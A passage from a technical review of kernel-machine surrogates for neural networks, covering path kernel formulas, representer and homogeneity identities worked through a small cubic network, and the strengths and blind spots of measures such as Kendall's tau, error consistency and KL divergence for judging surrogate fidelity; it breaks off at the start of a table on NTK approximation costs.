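This is already exact for any differentiable network trained in infinitely small steps. Domingos then defines the path kernel K_path(x, xᵢ) = ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt and multiplies and divides each term by it. The result looks like a kernel machine:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ(x) K_path(x, xᵢ) + f₀(x), with aᵢ(x) = −∫ Lᵢ′Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt / ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt.

The coefficient aᵢ(x) is minus the average loss derivative of example i over training, weighted at each moment by the example's similarity to x.

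The integral reproduces the trained outputs of the cubic network. For the input (0, 1), the kernel value with the training example is 9u₂⁴, and the loss derivative is −r. Since du₂ = 3ru₂² dt, the quantity to integrate, 9ru₂⁴ dt, equals 3u₂² du₂. Its integral is the change in u₂³, which is 0.168. Adding the initial output of 0.125 gives the trained output of 0.293. For the input (1, 0), the same calculation gives a change of 6.707, which added to the initial output of 1 gives 7.707.

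Domingos argued that the theorem makes deep networks much easier to interpret, because their weights are a superposition of training examples. He also argued that it casts doubt on the common view that deep learning discovers new representations of the data.

The coefficients depend on the test input, as Domingos remarks after the proof, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine each training example has the same weight for every input. Suppose training of the cubic network stops when its output on the training input reaches 7.92, 1% short of the target. The path kernel between the training example and the input (1, 0) is then 4.379, and its coefficient is 1.51. For the input (0, 1), the path kernel is 0.0749 and the coefficient is 2.22. The second coefficient is larger because the second input's kernel grew less during training, so the coefficient, which is an average over training, emphasizes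 the early period relatively more, when the error was large. A regression with the path kernel and a single weight of 1.53 would fit the training input but output 0.239 on (0, 1), where the network outputs 0.292.

If the coefficients may depend on x, the form of the sum is uninformative, because any function can be written this way with a single training example by setting a₁(x) = f(x)/K(x, x₁) wherever the kernel is not zero. The theorem's only content is therefore its formula for the coefficients, which is also flawed. The kernel can be positive early in training and negative later, and the weighted "average" can then fall outside the range of the values it averages. If the positive and negative parts cancel, the coefficient is undefined.

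Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, also find the dependence on x hard to interpret, and suggest stopping at the integral, before the division. They point out that the time derivative of the network is exactly a kernel machine. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, raise the same objection in terms of representer theorems, which express a trained model as a sum of kernel similarities whose coefficients depend only on the training data. The path kernel formula does not have this form, because its coefficients also depend on x.

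Domingos mentions a variant that moves the loss derivative inside the kernel, so that every coefficient becomes −1. The coefficients then no longer depend on x, but the result is no longer a kernel. A kernel is an inner product of feature vectors and must be symmetric, but here swapping the two inputs changes the value because the loss derivative depends only on the training example. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) make this criticism of a closely related construction in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*.

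### Training in finite steps

In practice, training takes steps of finite size, so the path integral becomes a sum over steps. Courtois and colleagues prove that using the kernel at the start of each step leaves an error of order Σηₖ², the sum of the squared step sizes. For 10,000 steps of size 0.001 that sum is 0.01, but the error also includes an unknown factor that depends on how sharply the network's output curves along the training path.

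In the cubic network, a first step of size 0.01 moves u from (1, 0.5) to (1.206, 0.552), which raises the first coefficient from 1 to 1.755. The kernel at the start of the step is 9 for the input (1, 0), so the predicted coefficient is 1 + 0.01 × 6.875 × 9 = 1.619. This prediction is too low because the tangent feature of the test input grows from 3 to 4.37 during the step.

Bell and colleagues remove this error by averaging the test input's gradient along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones, since that gradient changes as the parameters move. Each training example's gradient stays fixed because the training program computes it only once, at the start of the step. In the cubic network, the average is 3.661 instead of 3. The corrected kernel value is 3 × 3.661 = 10.98, and 0.01 × 6.875 × 10.98 = 0.755, which is exactly the rise that occurred. This works for any differentiable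 network because integrating a derivative along a line gives the total change.

Adding up N steps of size ε gives the exact path kernel formula:

f(x) = b + Σₛ Σᵢ aᵢₛ Kₛ(x, xᵢ), with aᵢₛ = −ε Lᵢ′(s),

where Kₛ is the corrected kernel for step s. The coefficients no longer depend on x, but they do depend on the step, so the formula is a sum of N kernel machines, one for each training step. The constant b has to be the same for every input. Bell and colleagues ensure this by setting the last layer's weights to zero before training, so that the network starts with the same output everywhere. To keep the kernel symmetric, they place training inputs and test inputs in two separate copies of the input space, with fixed gradients in one and averaged gradients in the other.

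The N machines merge into one if each example's loss derivative stays constant during training. Even though the errors shrink, Bell and colleagues keep the derivative constant by treating the final log-softmax, which turns logits into log-probabilities, as part of the network. The cross-entropy loss of an example is then minus the output for its true class, so the derivative is always −1. They note that this fails if the log-softmax belongs to the loss, and that with squared error the formula remains a sum of many machines.

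The effect of this manoeuvre is easiest to see with two classes. If p is the probability the network gives to the correct class, the gradient of log p is (1 − p) times the gradient of that class's logit. The factor 1 − p is the remaining error, which used to be the example's changing weight and is now part of its feature vector. The equivalence is exact, but every training example now has the same weight, so the weights no longer explain anything. All differences between examples come from the kernel, which can't be computed without the training history.

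Bell and colleagues checked the formula numerically. They first trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on three classes of points in 100 dimensions, with each class spread around its own centre. With 100 points per step to approximate the average gradient, the kernel formula reproduced the network's outputs to machine precision. They then trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and compared 1, 10 and 200 points per step. A single point, which amounts to the older path kernel, gave a visibly poor match, and they found that a close match required careful approximation of the average. These experiments confirm the algebra and the computer code, but they are not evidence that the kernel captures how the network classifies its inputs, because the results could hardly have come out otherwise.

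The kernel values were of limited help. In the three-class problem, an example's kernel value did not follow its distance from the test point, and examples near the decision boundary counted somewhat more than others of their class. Bell and colleagues conclude that most contributions to a prediction measure an overall change in the network's internal representation. A long list of such contributions gives little reason to single out particular examples.

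The computation also takes a lot of storage and processing. It requires the parameters saved at every training step and, when each step uses the whole data set, the gradient of every training example at every step. For 10,000 such steps on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, it requires 500 million gradients, each with about eleven million entries for a ResNet18. In *Novel Kernel Models and Exact Representor Theory for Neural Networks*, Shilton, Rana and colleagues (2024) derive a different exact formula for the change that one gradient step makes in a layered network. The formula includes interactions between training examples as well as each example's separate contribution, and its first-order approximation gives the NTK.

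### Random batches and adaptive optimisers

Most networks learn from small random batches, often with an optimiser that adjusts the steps. Bell and colleagues' formula extends to batches and varying step sizes but requires a record of the training run. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) instead replace the sequence of random steps with a continuous random process and prove formulas like Domingos's for four common optimisers.

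For plain stochastic gradient descent, the formula has the familiar integral, with the kernel evaluated along the random process. Momentum carries part of each step over to the next, so the formula compares the test input's current tangent features with a training example's tangent features at earlier times, using weights that decay exponentially with elapsed time. RMSprop rescales each parameter's steps according to its recent gradients, so its kernel gives less weight to parameters whose gradients have been large or erratic. Adam combines both effects.

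These formulas are approximate. They give the network's expected output over all random choices of batches, with an error proportional to the learning rate, or to its square root for Adam. The proofs require smooth networks, and Guo and colleagues leave a rigorous extension to ReLU networks for future work. An average over possible runs is useful for a theory of generalization, but explaining why one particular network misclassified an antelope as a deer requires a formula for that network.

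Even an exact record of one training run has a drawback as an explanation, because the credit each example receives depends on the order of training. Suppose a model with one parameter trains alternately on two identical pictures, and each step removes 90% of the remaining error. The first picture receives credit for 90% of the learned output on its first turn, 0.9% on its next, and so on, totaling 91%. The second picture receives the other 9%. Reversing the order swaps these shares, so the path formulas explain the same final model differently, even though they correctly describe which example changed the output at each step.

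### Representer formulas

A formula that depends only on the trained network would avoid this problem. The last-layer formula of Yeh and colleagues is one, but it holds only at a stationary point of a training loss that includes a penalty on the last-layer weights.

Ordinary training rarely stops at such a point with enough precision, so Yeh and colleagues finish by optimising the last layer alone more exactly. They used VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, and the CIFAR-10 dataset to test their refit for networks trained without the penalty. With a penalty strength of λ = 0.001, the procedure took less than a minute, and the correlation between the original and reconstructed probabilities was almost 1 on both training and test images.

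That correlation is evidence that the refit succeeded, but the attributions are harder to interpret. After refitting, an example's weight is proportional to the difference between the original network's probability and the refitted one, divided by λ, and no longer includes the true label. The weight measures how far the penalty keeps the refitted layer's output from the original output on that example, which is a strange way to measure what the network learned from it.

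Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, extend the formula to other kernels and give requirements under which an attribution must have this form. An example with no effect on its own prediction should have no effect on any other prediction. If one example has no effect on a second, the second should have none on the first. Around any closed chain of examples, the product of the effects should be the same in both directions. These requirements, together with continuity and a condition on determinants, hold if and only if the attribution is αᵢK(xᵢ, x), where αᵢ is the weight of training example xᵢ and K(xᵢ, x) is its kernel similarity to the test input x.

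Tsai and colleagues also require that the attributions add up to the network's output, a property they call efficiency. This is possible only if the network's function is a weighted sum of the kernel functions K(xᵢ, ·). The cubic network's function is not such a sum for its own after-kernel. With one training example, the second coefficient of every weighted sum is 1.3% of the first (1.75 to 137.02), but in the trained network it is 3.8%, so no weight makes the sum exact. In such cases, Tsai and colleagues recommend the closest approximation.

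Many existing methods fit this scheme. The last-layer kernel gives the formula of Yeh and colleagues, and the NTK also includes the other layers. Influence functions, which estimate the effect of a small change in a training example's weight, use a tangent kernel corrected for the curvature of the loss. TracIn adds up several such attributions, based on gradient similarities at different saved stages of training, so it resembles the path formulas.

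The scheme doesn't specify how to choose the weights, and different choices can give completely different results. One option is the derivative of the training loss at the network's final output. In the cubic network, that derivative is 8 − 8 = 0, so the only training example would get zero weight even though it determined the output. Tsai and colleagues suspect that this loss of information at convergence explains why their alternative, which accumulates the loss derivatives during training, did better in their retraining experiments.

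Fitting the weights to the network's outputs avoids the zero but does not determine the weights uniquely. A conjugate kernel built from 512 activations gives a 50,000 × 50,000 table of similarities for CIFAR-10, but the table's rank is at most 512, so there are at least 49,488 independent ways to change the weights without changing any prediction. Tsai and colleagues prove that all these solutions give the same surrogate, and they use the derivative of the surrogate's loss to select one. They also note that the examples used for the fit need not be those that trained the network. One could refit the last layer on photographs the network had never seen and write its output precisely as a sum over those photographs. The formula would be correct for the surrogate but would misrepresent how the network was trained.

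### Homogeneous networks

Homogeneous networks have an exact linear model in tangent features that requires no fitting. A network is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its parameters by any positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, note that fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without bias terms are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers. A skip connection that passes a layer's input on unchanged generally breaks homogeneity because it adds terms of different degrees, so standard ResNets are not homogeneous.

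Differentiating f(x; cθ) = c^L f(x; θ) with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives ∇f(x) · θ = L f(x), or

f(x) = (1/L) ∇f(x) · θ.

The output is exactly linear in the tangent features, and each coefficient is the corresponding parameter divided by the degree L, which is 3 for the cubic network. On the input (0, 1), that network's only nonzero tangent feature is 1.322 and the corresponding parameter is 0.664, so the formula gives 1.322 × 0.664 / 3 = 0.293, the trained network's output. The formula doesn't require the training history or a very wide network.

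The identity also contains no training examples. It holds for any parameter values, including the random weights of an untrained network. Turning it into a data attribution requires writing θ as a weighted sum of the training examples' gradients. If θ = Σ cᵢ∇f(xᵢ), then f(x) = (1/L) Σ cᵢK(x, xᵢ), and the network is exactly a kernel machine with its after-kernel. In the cubic network, θ is (1.975, 0.664) and the only training gradient is (11.706, 1.322). The first entry is 3.0 times the second in θ but 8.9 times the second in the gradient, so θ is not a multiple of the gradient and cannot be written as such a sum.

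Weight decay, a steady pull of all parameters toward zero, can repair this. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) derives the result from the homogeneity identity. If training settles at a nonzero stationary point, the pull of the penalty, λθ, must equal the pull of the examples, −Σ Lᵢ′∇f(xᵢ). That puts θ in the span of the training gradients, and therefore

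f(x) = −(1/(λL)) Σ Lᵢ′ K(x, xᵢ).

This is a proper kernel machine. Its weights are the same for every test input, it uses only the final network, and it no longer includes the initial function.

In the cubic example with λ = 0.12, training first fits the target approximately, and the penalty then slowly shrinks the smaller parameter to zero. The final coefficients are 7.98 and 0. The remaining error is 0.0200, so the weight of the training example is 0.0200/(0.12 × 3) = 0.0556. Multiplying this weight by the example's after-kernel value with the input (1, 0), which is 143.5, gives 7.98, matching the first coefficient. The formula is exact for this network, but adding a penalty to make a network explainable can change the function it learns. Without weight decay, the second coefficient was 0.293.

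Lauditi and colleagues observed the same contrast in a real classification task. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 units on 300 images from two CIFAR-10 classes. Regression with the final kernel matched the network's test outputs well when they trained with weight decay, but did not match them when they trained without it.

Classifiers without weight decay may approach the same structure if trained for long enough. Lyu and Li assume a homogeneous network that at some point classifies all its training examples correctly, and a loss with an exponential tail, such as cross-entropy. The parameters then grow without limit, so only their direction can converge. They prove that any direction to which the parameters keep returning satisfies the first-order optimality (KKT) conditions for the problem of finding the smallest parameters for which every training example has yᵢf(xᵢ)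 ≥ 1, where the label yᵢ is 1 or −1. Their proof covers ReLU networks only for infinitely small steps, because for finite steps it requires a smooth network.

The KKT conditions say that θ = Σ λᵢyᵢ∇f(xᵢ), with nonnegative λᵢ that can be positive only for examples where yᵢf(xᵢ) is exactly 1. The homogeneity identity then gives

f(x) = (1/L) Σ λᵢyᵢK(x, xᵢ),

a sum over only those training examples that lie closest to the decision boundary. This is the most informative of the exact formulas, since it has fixed weights and can leave most of the training set out.

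Ordinary training stops far short of this limit, because the size of the parameters grows only as the L-th root of log t, where t is the training time. Suppose the cubic network learns to classify (1, 1) as positive with the logistic loss. The quantity 1/u₂ − 1/u₁ still equals 1 throughout training, so u₂ approaches 1 while u₁ grows without limit. The direction of the parameters therefore approaches (1, 0). When u₁ reaches 3, the loss is about 10⁻¹². The network's coefficients are then 27 and 0.42, but a regression on the after-kernel that matches the training output gives 27.3 and 0.11. On the input (0, 1), the regression's output is still too small by a factor of about four.

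### What the exact formulas recover

The table compares the formulas for the original cubic network, trained with squared loss and without weight decay.

| Model or formula | Output on (0, 1) | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.293 | – |
| Linearized network | 0.529 | Initial kernel and initial output |
| After-kernel regression from zero | 0.101 | Final parameters |
| After-kernel regression plus initial function | 0.212 | Final and initial parameters |
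| Path integral | 0.293 | Parameters and errors throughout training |
| Homogeneity identity | 0.293 | Final parameters, but no training examples |

The path integral and the homogeneity identity both recover the trained value, but they explain little about it. The path integral is computed over the whole training run, and the share it assigns to each training example can change with the order of the examples even when the final network does not. The homogeneity identity restates the network in other terms and would still hold if the network had been trained on different data. A useful surrogate needs one fixed weight per training example and a kernel computed from the finished network. After-kernel regression meets both requirements, but in this example it does not recover the trained value.

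The example was built to expose that gap, which may be smaller in real networks. Lauditi and colleagues cite several studies in which regression with the final kernel closely approximated a network that had learned features, but they add that no complete theory explains when or why this happens. The agreement therefore has to be measured for an ordinary network.

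## Measures of agreement and what each one misses

A ten-class network and its surrogate together produce 200,000 probabilities on 10,000 test images. A measure of output fidelity reduces these to one number, so a surrogate can score well and still differ from the network in ways that don't affect the score.

### Right and wrong answers

The test accuracy differential is the surrogate's test accuracy minus the network's. Engel and colleagues report it for comparison with earlier work but consider it a flawed measure of faithfulness, because it doesn't depend on which inputs each model gets right. If both models classify 90% of the test images correctly, the differential is zero whether they fail on the same images or on entirely different ones. According to *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), if the two accuracies are a and b, the share of inputs that both models get right lies between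 a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b. In this example, the share could be anywhere from 80% to 90%.

Accuracy and agreement can move in opposite directions. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, trained image classifiers to copy the outputs of other classifiers with the same architecture. On CIFAR-100, adding synthetic training images made the copies agree with the original more often but classify fewer test images correctly. With few synthetic images, the copies were more accurate than the original, which is possible only because they did not copy it exactly.

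Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which both models give the highest probability to the same class. It tends to rise with accuracy. Stanton and colleagues illustrate this with three unrelated models whose accuracies are 55%, 75% and 95%. The 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of inputs, while the 75% model must agree with it on at least 70%. The 75% model therefore looks like a better copy of the 95% model, although neither is a copy.

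One remedy is to subtract the agreement expected by chance. If two models are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right or both are wrong on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of inputs, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out. Error consistency is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by 1 minus the expected agreement. At these accuracies, an observed agreement of 93% gives an error consistency of only 0.025/0.095 = 0.26. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025), this measure is undefined when both models are perfect, and a difference in accuracy limits how high it can go. With accuracies of 95% and 90%, it can't exceed 0.64, even if the worse model makes every error the better one makes.

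Engel and colleagues use the misclassification coincidence rate, which is the number of inputs that both models assign to the same wrong class divided by the number that at least one model gets wrong. Suppose each model misclassifies 10 images, both misclassify 8 of the same images, and they choose the same wrong class for 6 of those 8. At least one model is wrong on 12 images, so the rate is 6/12 = 0.5. Inputs that both models classify correctly are excluded, so high accuracy alone can't produce a high rate.

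Two unrelated networks can also share errors because the test labels are wrong. Suppose 5% of the test images are mislabelled and both networks recognise what these images really show, so both are marked wrong on them. If each network also misclassifies another 2% of the images, with no overlap between the two sets, the rate is 5/(5 + 2 + 2) = 0.56. The rate also ignores confidence. At its maximum of 1, the two models choose the same class for every input, but one may give that class a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.99.

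### Correlations between probabilities

The Pearson correlation and Kendall's tau both use the probabilities. The Pearson correlation is 1 when the two models' probabilities, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line. Tau depends only on the order of the probabilities. A pair of inputs is concordant if both models give the higher probability to the same input, and discordant otherwise. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs.

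Suppose a network gives four inputs the probabilities 0.99, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.20, and its surrogate gives them 0.95, 0.97, 0.55 and 0.30. The two models order five of the six pairs of inputs the same way and disagree only about the first two inputs. Tau is therefore (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, while the Pearson correlation is 0.98. The share of pairs that both models order the same way is (1 + tau)/2, which is 83% here. A tau of 0 means the models agree on half the pairs, as expected by chance, and a tau of 0.7 means they disagree on 15%.

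Engel and colleagues justify their preference for tau with a thought experiment. Two classifiers for a two-class task have nothing in common except that both are nearly always right. Each outputs a value near 0 for one class and near 1 for the other, plus a little independent random noise. If half the inputs belong to each class, plotting one classifier's outputs against the other's gives two tight clusters at (0, 0) and (1, 1). A straight line fits these clusters well regardless of how the points are arranged within each one, so the Pearson correlation is close to 1.

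The expected tau is only 0.5. Half of all pairs contain one input from each class, and both classifiers order these pairs the same way. In the other half, both inputs belong to the same class, so their order depends only on noise and the classifiers agree half the time. Altogether, they order 75% of pairs the same way and 25% differently, and tau is the difference between these two fractions.

Engel and colleagues then replace the second classifier with a slightly noisy copy of the first. The Pearson correlation stays near 1, but tau rises to 0.75. As the noise shrinks, tau approaches 1 more slowly than the other correlations they tried, so it is better at separating good surrogates from very good ones. The thought experiment also implies that a tau of 0.5 is not evidence of a connection between the classifiers in this setting.

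Tau can also be low for an excellent surrogate, because all pairs count equally. Suppose an accurate network and its surrogate both give the same 900 of 1,000 images a probability between 0.999 and 1, but the surrogate orders those images at random. About 81% of all pairs consist of two such images, so tau is only about 0.19 even if the surrogate orders all the remaining pairs correctly. Yet the two models' probabilities differ by at most 0.001 on those 900 images. Taken literally, Engel and colleagues' formula also counts ties as discordant, so a network compared with itself would score below 1 if several of its probabilities rounded to exactly 1.

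Conversely, a surrogate can have a tau of 1 even if all its probabilities are too low. Engel and colleagues respond that some increasing function would then convert the surrogate's outputs into the network's. They fit such a function, either a straight line or one of two S-shaped curves, on half of the test set and compute R² on the other half. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the network's outputs.

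R² has the same problem with clusters as the Pearson correlation. Engel and colleagues also leave out probabilities very close to 1 because they cause numerical errors. An accurate network may give such probabilities to much of the test set. The fitted curve also matters for the explanation, because the attributions add up to the surrogate's logit, not to the converted output. In a two-class task, if the curve is a logistic function running from 0 to 1, the network's logit is the surrogate's logit rescaled and shifted, so one can adjust the attributions to match. For the other S-shaped curve, no single rescaling works for all inputs.

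The assumptions of the thought experiment also let us calculate the scores that two unrelated classifiers would reach on the other measures. The scores in the table hold when noise is negligible and the classifiers have equal accuracy and independent errors.

| Measure | Both 90% accurate | Both 95% accurate | Both 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy differential | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-1 agreement | 0.82 | 0.905 | 0.98 |
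| Error consistency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misclassification coincidence rate | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| R² after the best linear map | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

### The floor for the correct-class probability

The floor of 0.5 does not apply to Engel and colleagues' measure, because they rank inputs by the probability the network gives the correct class. An accurate network makes that probability close to 1 whatever the class is, so the outputs form one cluster instead of two. If the differences within that cluster were only independent noise, two unrelated ten-class networks would have a tau of 0. Ranking by the probability of one fixed class, such as "deer", would produce two clusters again, with a tenth of the images in one and nine tenths in the other. Only 18% of pairs would contain one image from each cluster,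 so the floor would be about 0.18.

Real networks with the same accuracy also tend to find the same images hard, such as a small, blurred deer half hidden by grass. Suppose the test images fall into K equally large levels of difficulty, and two networks agree about the levels but order the images within each level at random. Their tau is then 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 for two levels and 0.75 for four. The right floor therefore has to be measured, because it depends on how much competent networks agree about difficulty.

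Some evidence suggests that this agreement is substantial. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) compared 43 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each pair of classes, they found the direction in a network's last-layer activations that best separates the two, and recorded each image's position along it. They then correlated these positions between networks within each class, which removes the effect of the clusters. The correlation between networks was about as strong as the correlation between recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys, which was 0.57. These correlations are between activations rather than output probabilities, but they make a floor of zero implausible.

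A second network, trained independently with the same architecture and data, would provide the missing comparison. If a surrogate of the first network matches the second just as well, its score reflects what any competent network would do. Stanton and colleagues ran a similar control by training copies of a different original. In many cases, those copies agreed with the first original nearly as often as its own copies did. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports each copy's agreement as a difference from that of a separately trained baseline. Engel and colleagues trained 100 networks in each of four experiments on two-class tasks to estimate uncertainty, so the control would require no further training for those experiments.

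### What one probability leaves out

With more than two classes, even a tau of 1 on the correct-class probability doesn't mean that the surrogate's full output matches the network's. Suppose a network gives a picture of a deer probabilities of 0.4 for "deer" and 0.6 for "horse". Its surrogate also gives "deer" 0.4 but divides the remaining 0.6 equally among the other nine classes, so the network answers "horse" and the surrogate answers "deer". If the correct-class probabilities matched like this on every input, tau would be 1, but that probability alone still wouldn't determine the network's answer. Engel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and report the misclassification coincidence rate partly to compensate for it. The correct-class probability also can't be identified for a new, unlabelled input, because its correct class is unknown.

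Agreement on the top class is also weak evidence that a surrogate matches the network on the other classes. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) tested explanations that describe an image classifier's output as a weighted sum of concepts, which are directions in its last hidden layer. They kept the correct directions but drew the weights at random. The surrogate still chose the same class as the network on 97.5% of images, but the rank correlation between the two models' outputs fell from 1 to 0.13.

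The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two models' full predicted distributions. For one input it is Σ p log(p/q), where p is the network's probability for a class and q is the surrogate's. Stanton and colleagues average it over the test set. It is zero only if the distributions are equal, but differences between unlikely classes hardly affect it. If a network's logits for three classes are 12, 5 and 0 and the surrogate's are 12, 0 and 5, the divergence is only 0.0045, although the models disagree about which class is second most likely.

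The divergence can be much larger for a harmless difference. Suppose that in a two-class task the network's logit is 4 and the surrogate's is 2. Doubling the surrogate's attributions would make the logits match without changing any example's relative share, yet the divergence is 0.073, about sixteen times as large as in the three-class example. Comparing logits directly would reveal the swapped classes, but logits have no fixed scale, and averaging over many classes dilutes errors on the predicted one. Kumar and Ahuja therefore measure errors in both the probabilities and the logits, for all classes.

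Two models can also have very different internal representations when the divergence between their outputs is small. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) constructs pairs of models whose last-layer activations form one cluster per class, arranged differently in each model. Classes that are neighbours in one model are far apart in the other. As the output weights grow, both models give almost all the probability to the same class and the divergence approaches zero. The activations don't change, however, and no linear transformation maps one model's activations to the other's. Nielsen and colleagues also found substantial internal differences between CIFAR-10 classifiers that performed similarly well.

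Models whose activations differ in this way must have different conjugate kernels, so two models can give nearly identical outputs while their kernels assign different similarities to the same training examples. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) shows that these differences are limited when the models' logits are close. Closeness in KL divergence gives a similar guarantee only if all probabilities are bounded away from zero, and even then the guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice.

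### The class of the most similar training example

Some studies check the similarities instead of the outputs. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the identical class test, which checks whether the training example most similar to a test input belongs to the class that the network predicted. With C equally common classes, a random choice passes one time in C. Cosine similarity between the raw inputs, which doesn't involve the network, passed in 67% of cases on average. A program that looked up the network's prediction and returned any training example with that label would always pass.

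Hanawa and colleagues regard the class test as a minimum requirement for plausible explanations. They test faithfulness separately, by comparing how a similarity measure ranks the training examples under the trained network and under a randomly initialised one. If the two rankings are similar, the measure doesn't depend enough on what the network learned. Cosine similarity over the activations of all hidden layers passed the class test in 87% of cases but failed the faithfulness test.

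The cosine between loss gradients did best on the class test, at 99.6%, but loss gradients have an advantage over tangent features because they depend on labels. The label is the true class for a training example and the predicted class for a test input. In a linear classifier, the cosine between two loss gradients equals the cosine between the inputs multiplied by the cosine between the prediction errors, and the error cosine can't be negative when the labels match. The labels therefore help the right class come first.

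A faithful surrogate can also fail the class test, because the most similar example may have a small weight and come from another class. The test does not show the effect of removing that example, which retraining studies measure with a linear datamodeling score.

### Fidelity to the network and accuracy on the task

Eshbaugh applies R² to the simplest kind of surrogate, a linear model g of the raw inputs fitted to the predictions of a network f. The result is the linearity score:

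λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)).

For the network that predicts insurance costs, the score was 0.92.

The surrogate closely matched the network, so it is surprising that it predicted the actual costs much less well than the direct linear regression, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.78. If both linear models are exact least-squares fits, judged on the data they were fitted to, this gap can arise only if the network's errors are partly a linear function of the inputs. The network's R² was 0.87, so its errors amount to 0.13 of the variance in costs. Under these assumptions, a linear correction would remove 0.11 of that and raise the network's R² to 0.98. A well-trained network should not leave room for such an easy improvement, so part of the gap may come from how the surrogate was fitted or from chance differences between the training and test data.

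In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices, using homes from the middle 80% of the income distribution. The linearity score was about 0.65 both on other homes from that range and on homes in the top 10%. The surrogate's root mean squared error on the actual prices was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle range, but 0.086 lower in the top 10%. The network predicted prices less accurately there, but the surrogate still matched it as closely as in the middle range. In the bottom 10%, the linearity score fell to 0.29, so a single score for a whole data set can hide a region where the surrogate matches the network poorly.

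Given these results, a surrogate that closely matches the network may still omit the patterns that make the network better than a simple model. This is a problem for anyone using the surrogate to learn what drives medical costs or house prices, but not an objection to using it to explain the network's own predictions, including its errors. The unmatched 8% of variance in the insurance experiment still matters if the question is what the network learned beyond a linear trend. Eshbaugh's figures do not carry over to a kernel surrogate, because it can capture nonlinear patterns of this kind.

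## Direct comparison of surrogate and network outputs

Most earlier studies of kernel surrogates checked only whether the surrogate was as accurate as the network. Engel and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the two models assigned to the correct class on the same test inputs. They used after-kernels, which take so long to compute for networks of ordinary size that faster approximations are useful. How well a surrogate matched its network depended on the approximation, how they scaled the kernel, and how they fitted the weights.

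### Approximations of the tangent kernel

For a network with C classes, the full eNTK of two inputs is a C × C table. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and 50,000 training images, so the full kernel for its training set has 500,000 rows and 500,000 columns. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, calculate that this kernel takes over 1.8 terabytes of memory, whereas a kernel with one number per pair of images takes about 18 gigabytes.

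The trace NTK gets down to one number by comparing only gradients of the same class and adding up the results. If gⱼ(x) is the gradient of the logit for class j, and ‖g(x)‖ is the square root of Σ ‖gⱼ(x)‖², then

trNTK(x, x′) = Σ gⱼ(x) · gⱼ(x′) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(x′)‖).

The numerator alone is the unnormalized kernel, and dividing it by the two lengths gives a cosine. Engel and colleagues chose this scaling partly because it keeps training examples with very long gradients from dominating the kernel. It also keeps similarities between −1 and 1, a convenient range for the algorithm that fits the weights.

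The pseudo-NTK saves more by adding up the logits before taking the gradient, so each input needs one gradient instead of C. With F(x) = Σ fⱼ(x), it is

pNTK(x, x′) = (1/C) ∇F(x) · ∇F(x′).

The pseudo-NTK is motivated by networks at initialization. If the last-layer weights for each of the C classes are independent, mean-zero normal random numbers, their sum over classes divided by √C has the same distribution as the weights for any single class, so the scaled sum of the logits behaves like one ordinary logit. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that, for fully connected ReLU networks with standard random initialization, the relative error of the pseudo-NTK shrinks with high probability at least as fast as 1/√n as the width n grows. They measure this error in the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Kernel regression predictions from the pseudo-NTK and the full NTK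 approach each other at the same rate.

The bound doesn't cover trained networks, which are the ones that need explaining. In experiments on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Mohamadi and colleagues found that the two kernels moved further apart during training, while the difference between their regressions' predictions shrank and had almost vanished after 50 passes through the data. The researchers have no explanation for this, but it means a poor approximation of the kernel can still give a good approximation of the kernel's predictions.

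Random projection shortens the gradients themselves. Engel and colleagues multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which for ResNet18 reduces it from about eleven million numbers to 10,240. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such a projection roughly preserves inner products if the projected gradients have enough dimensions. For two gradients at right angles, the typical error in the cosine is about 1/√10,240, or 0.01. Engel and colleagues apply the projection to both the trace NTK and the pseudo-NTK, and scale both results to cosines.

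The remaining two kernels use activations rather than gradients. One is the conjugate kernel (CK), again scaled to a cosine similarity. The other, the embedding kernel, sums the inner products of activations from many layers and rescales the total.

The next table shows the main computing requirements for N training examples, P parameters and projected gradients of length K, excluding those for running the network. The times are for a single A100 graphics processor.

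| Kernel | Multiplications | ResNet18 | BERT-base |
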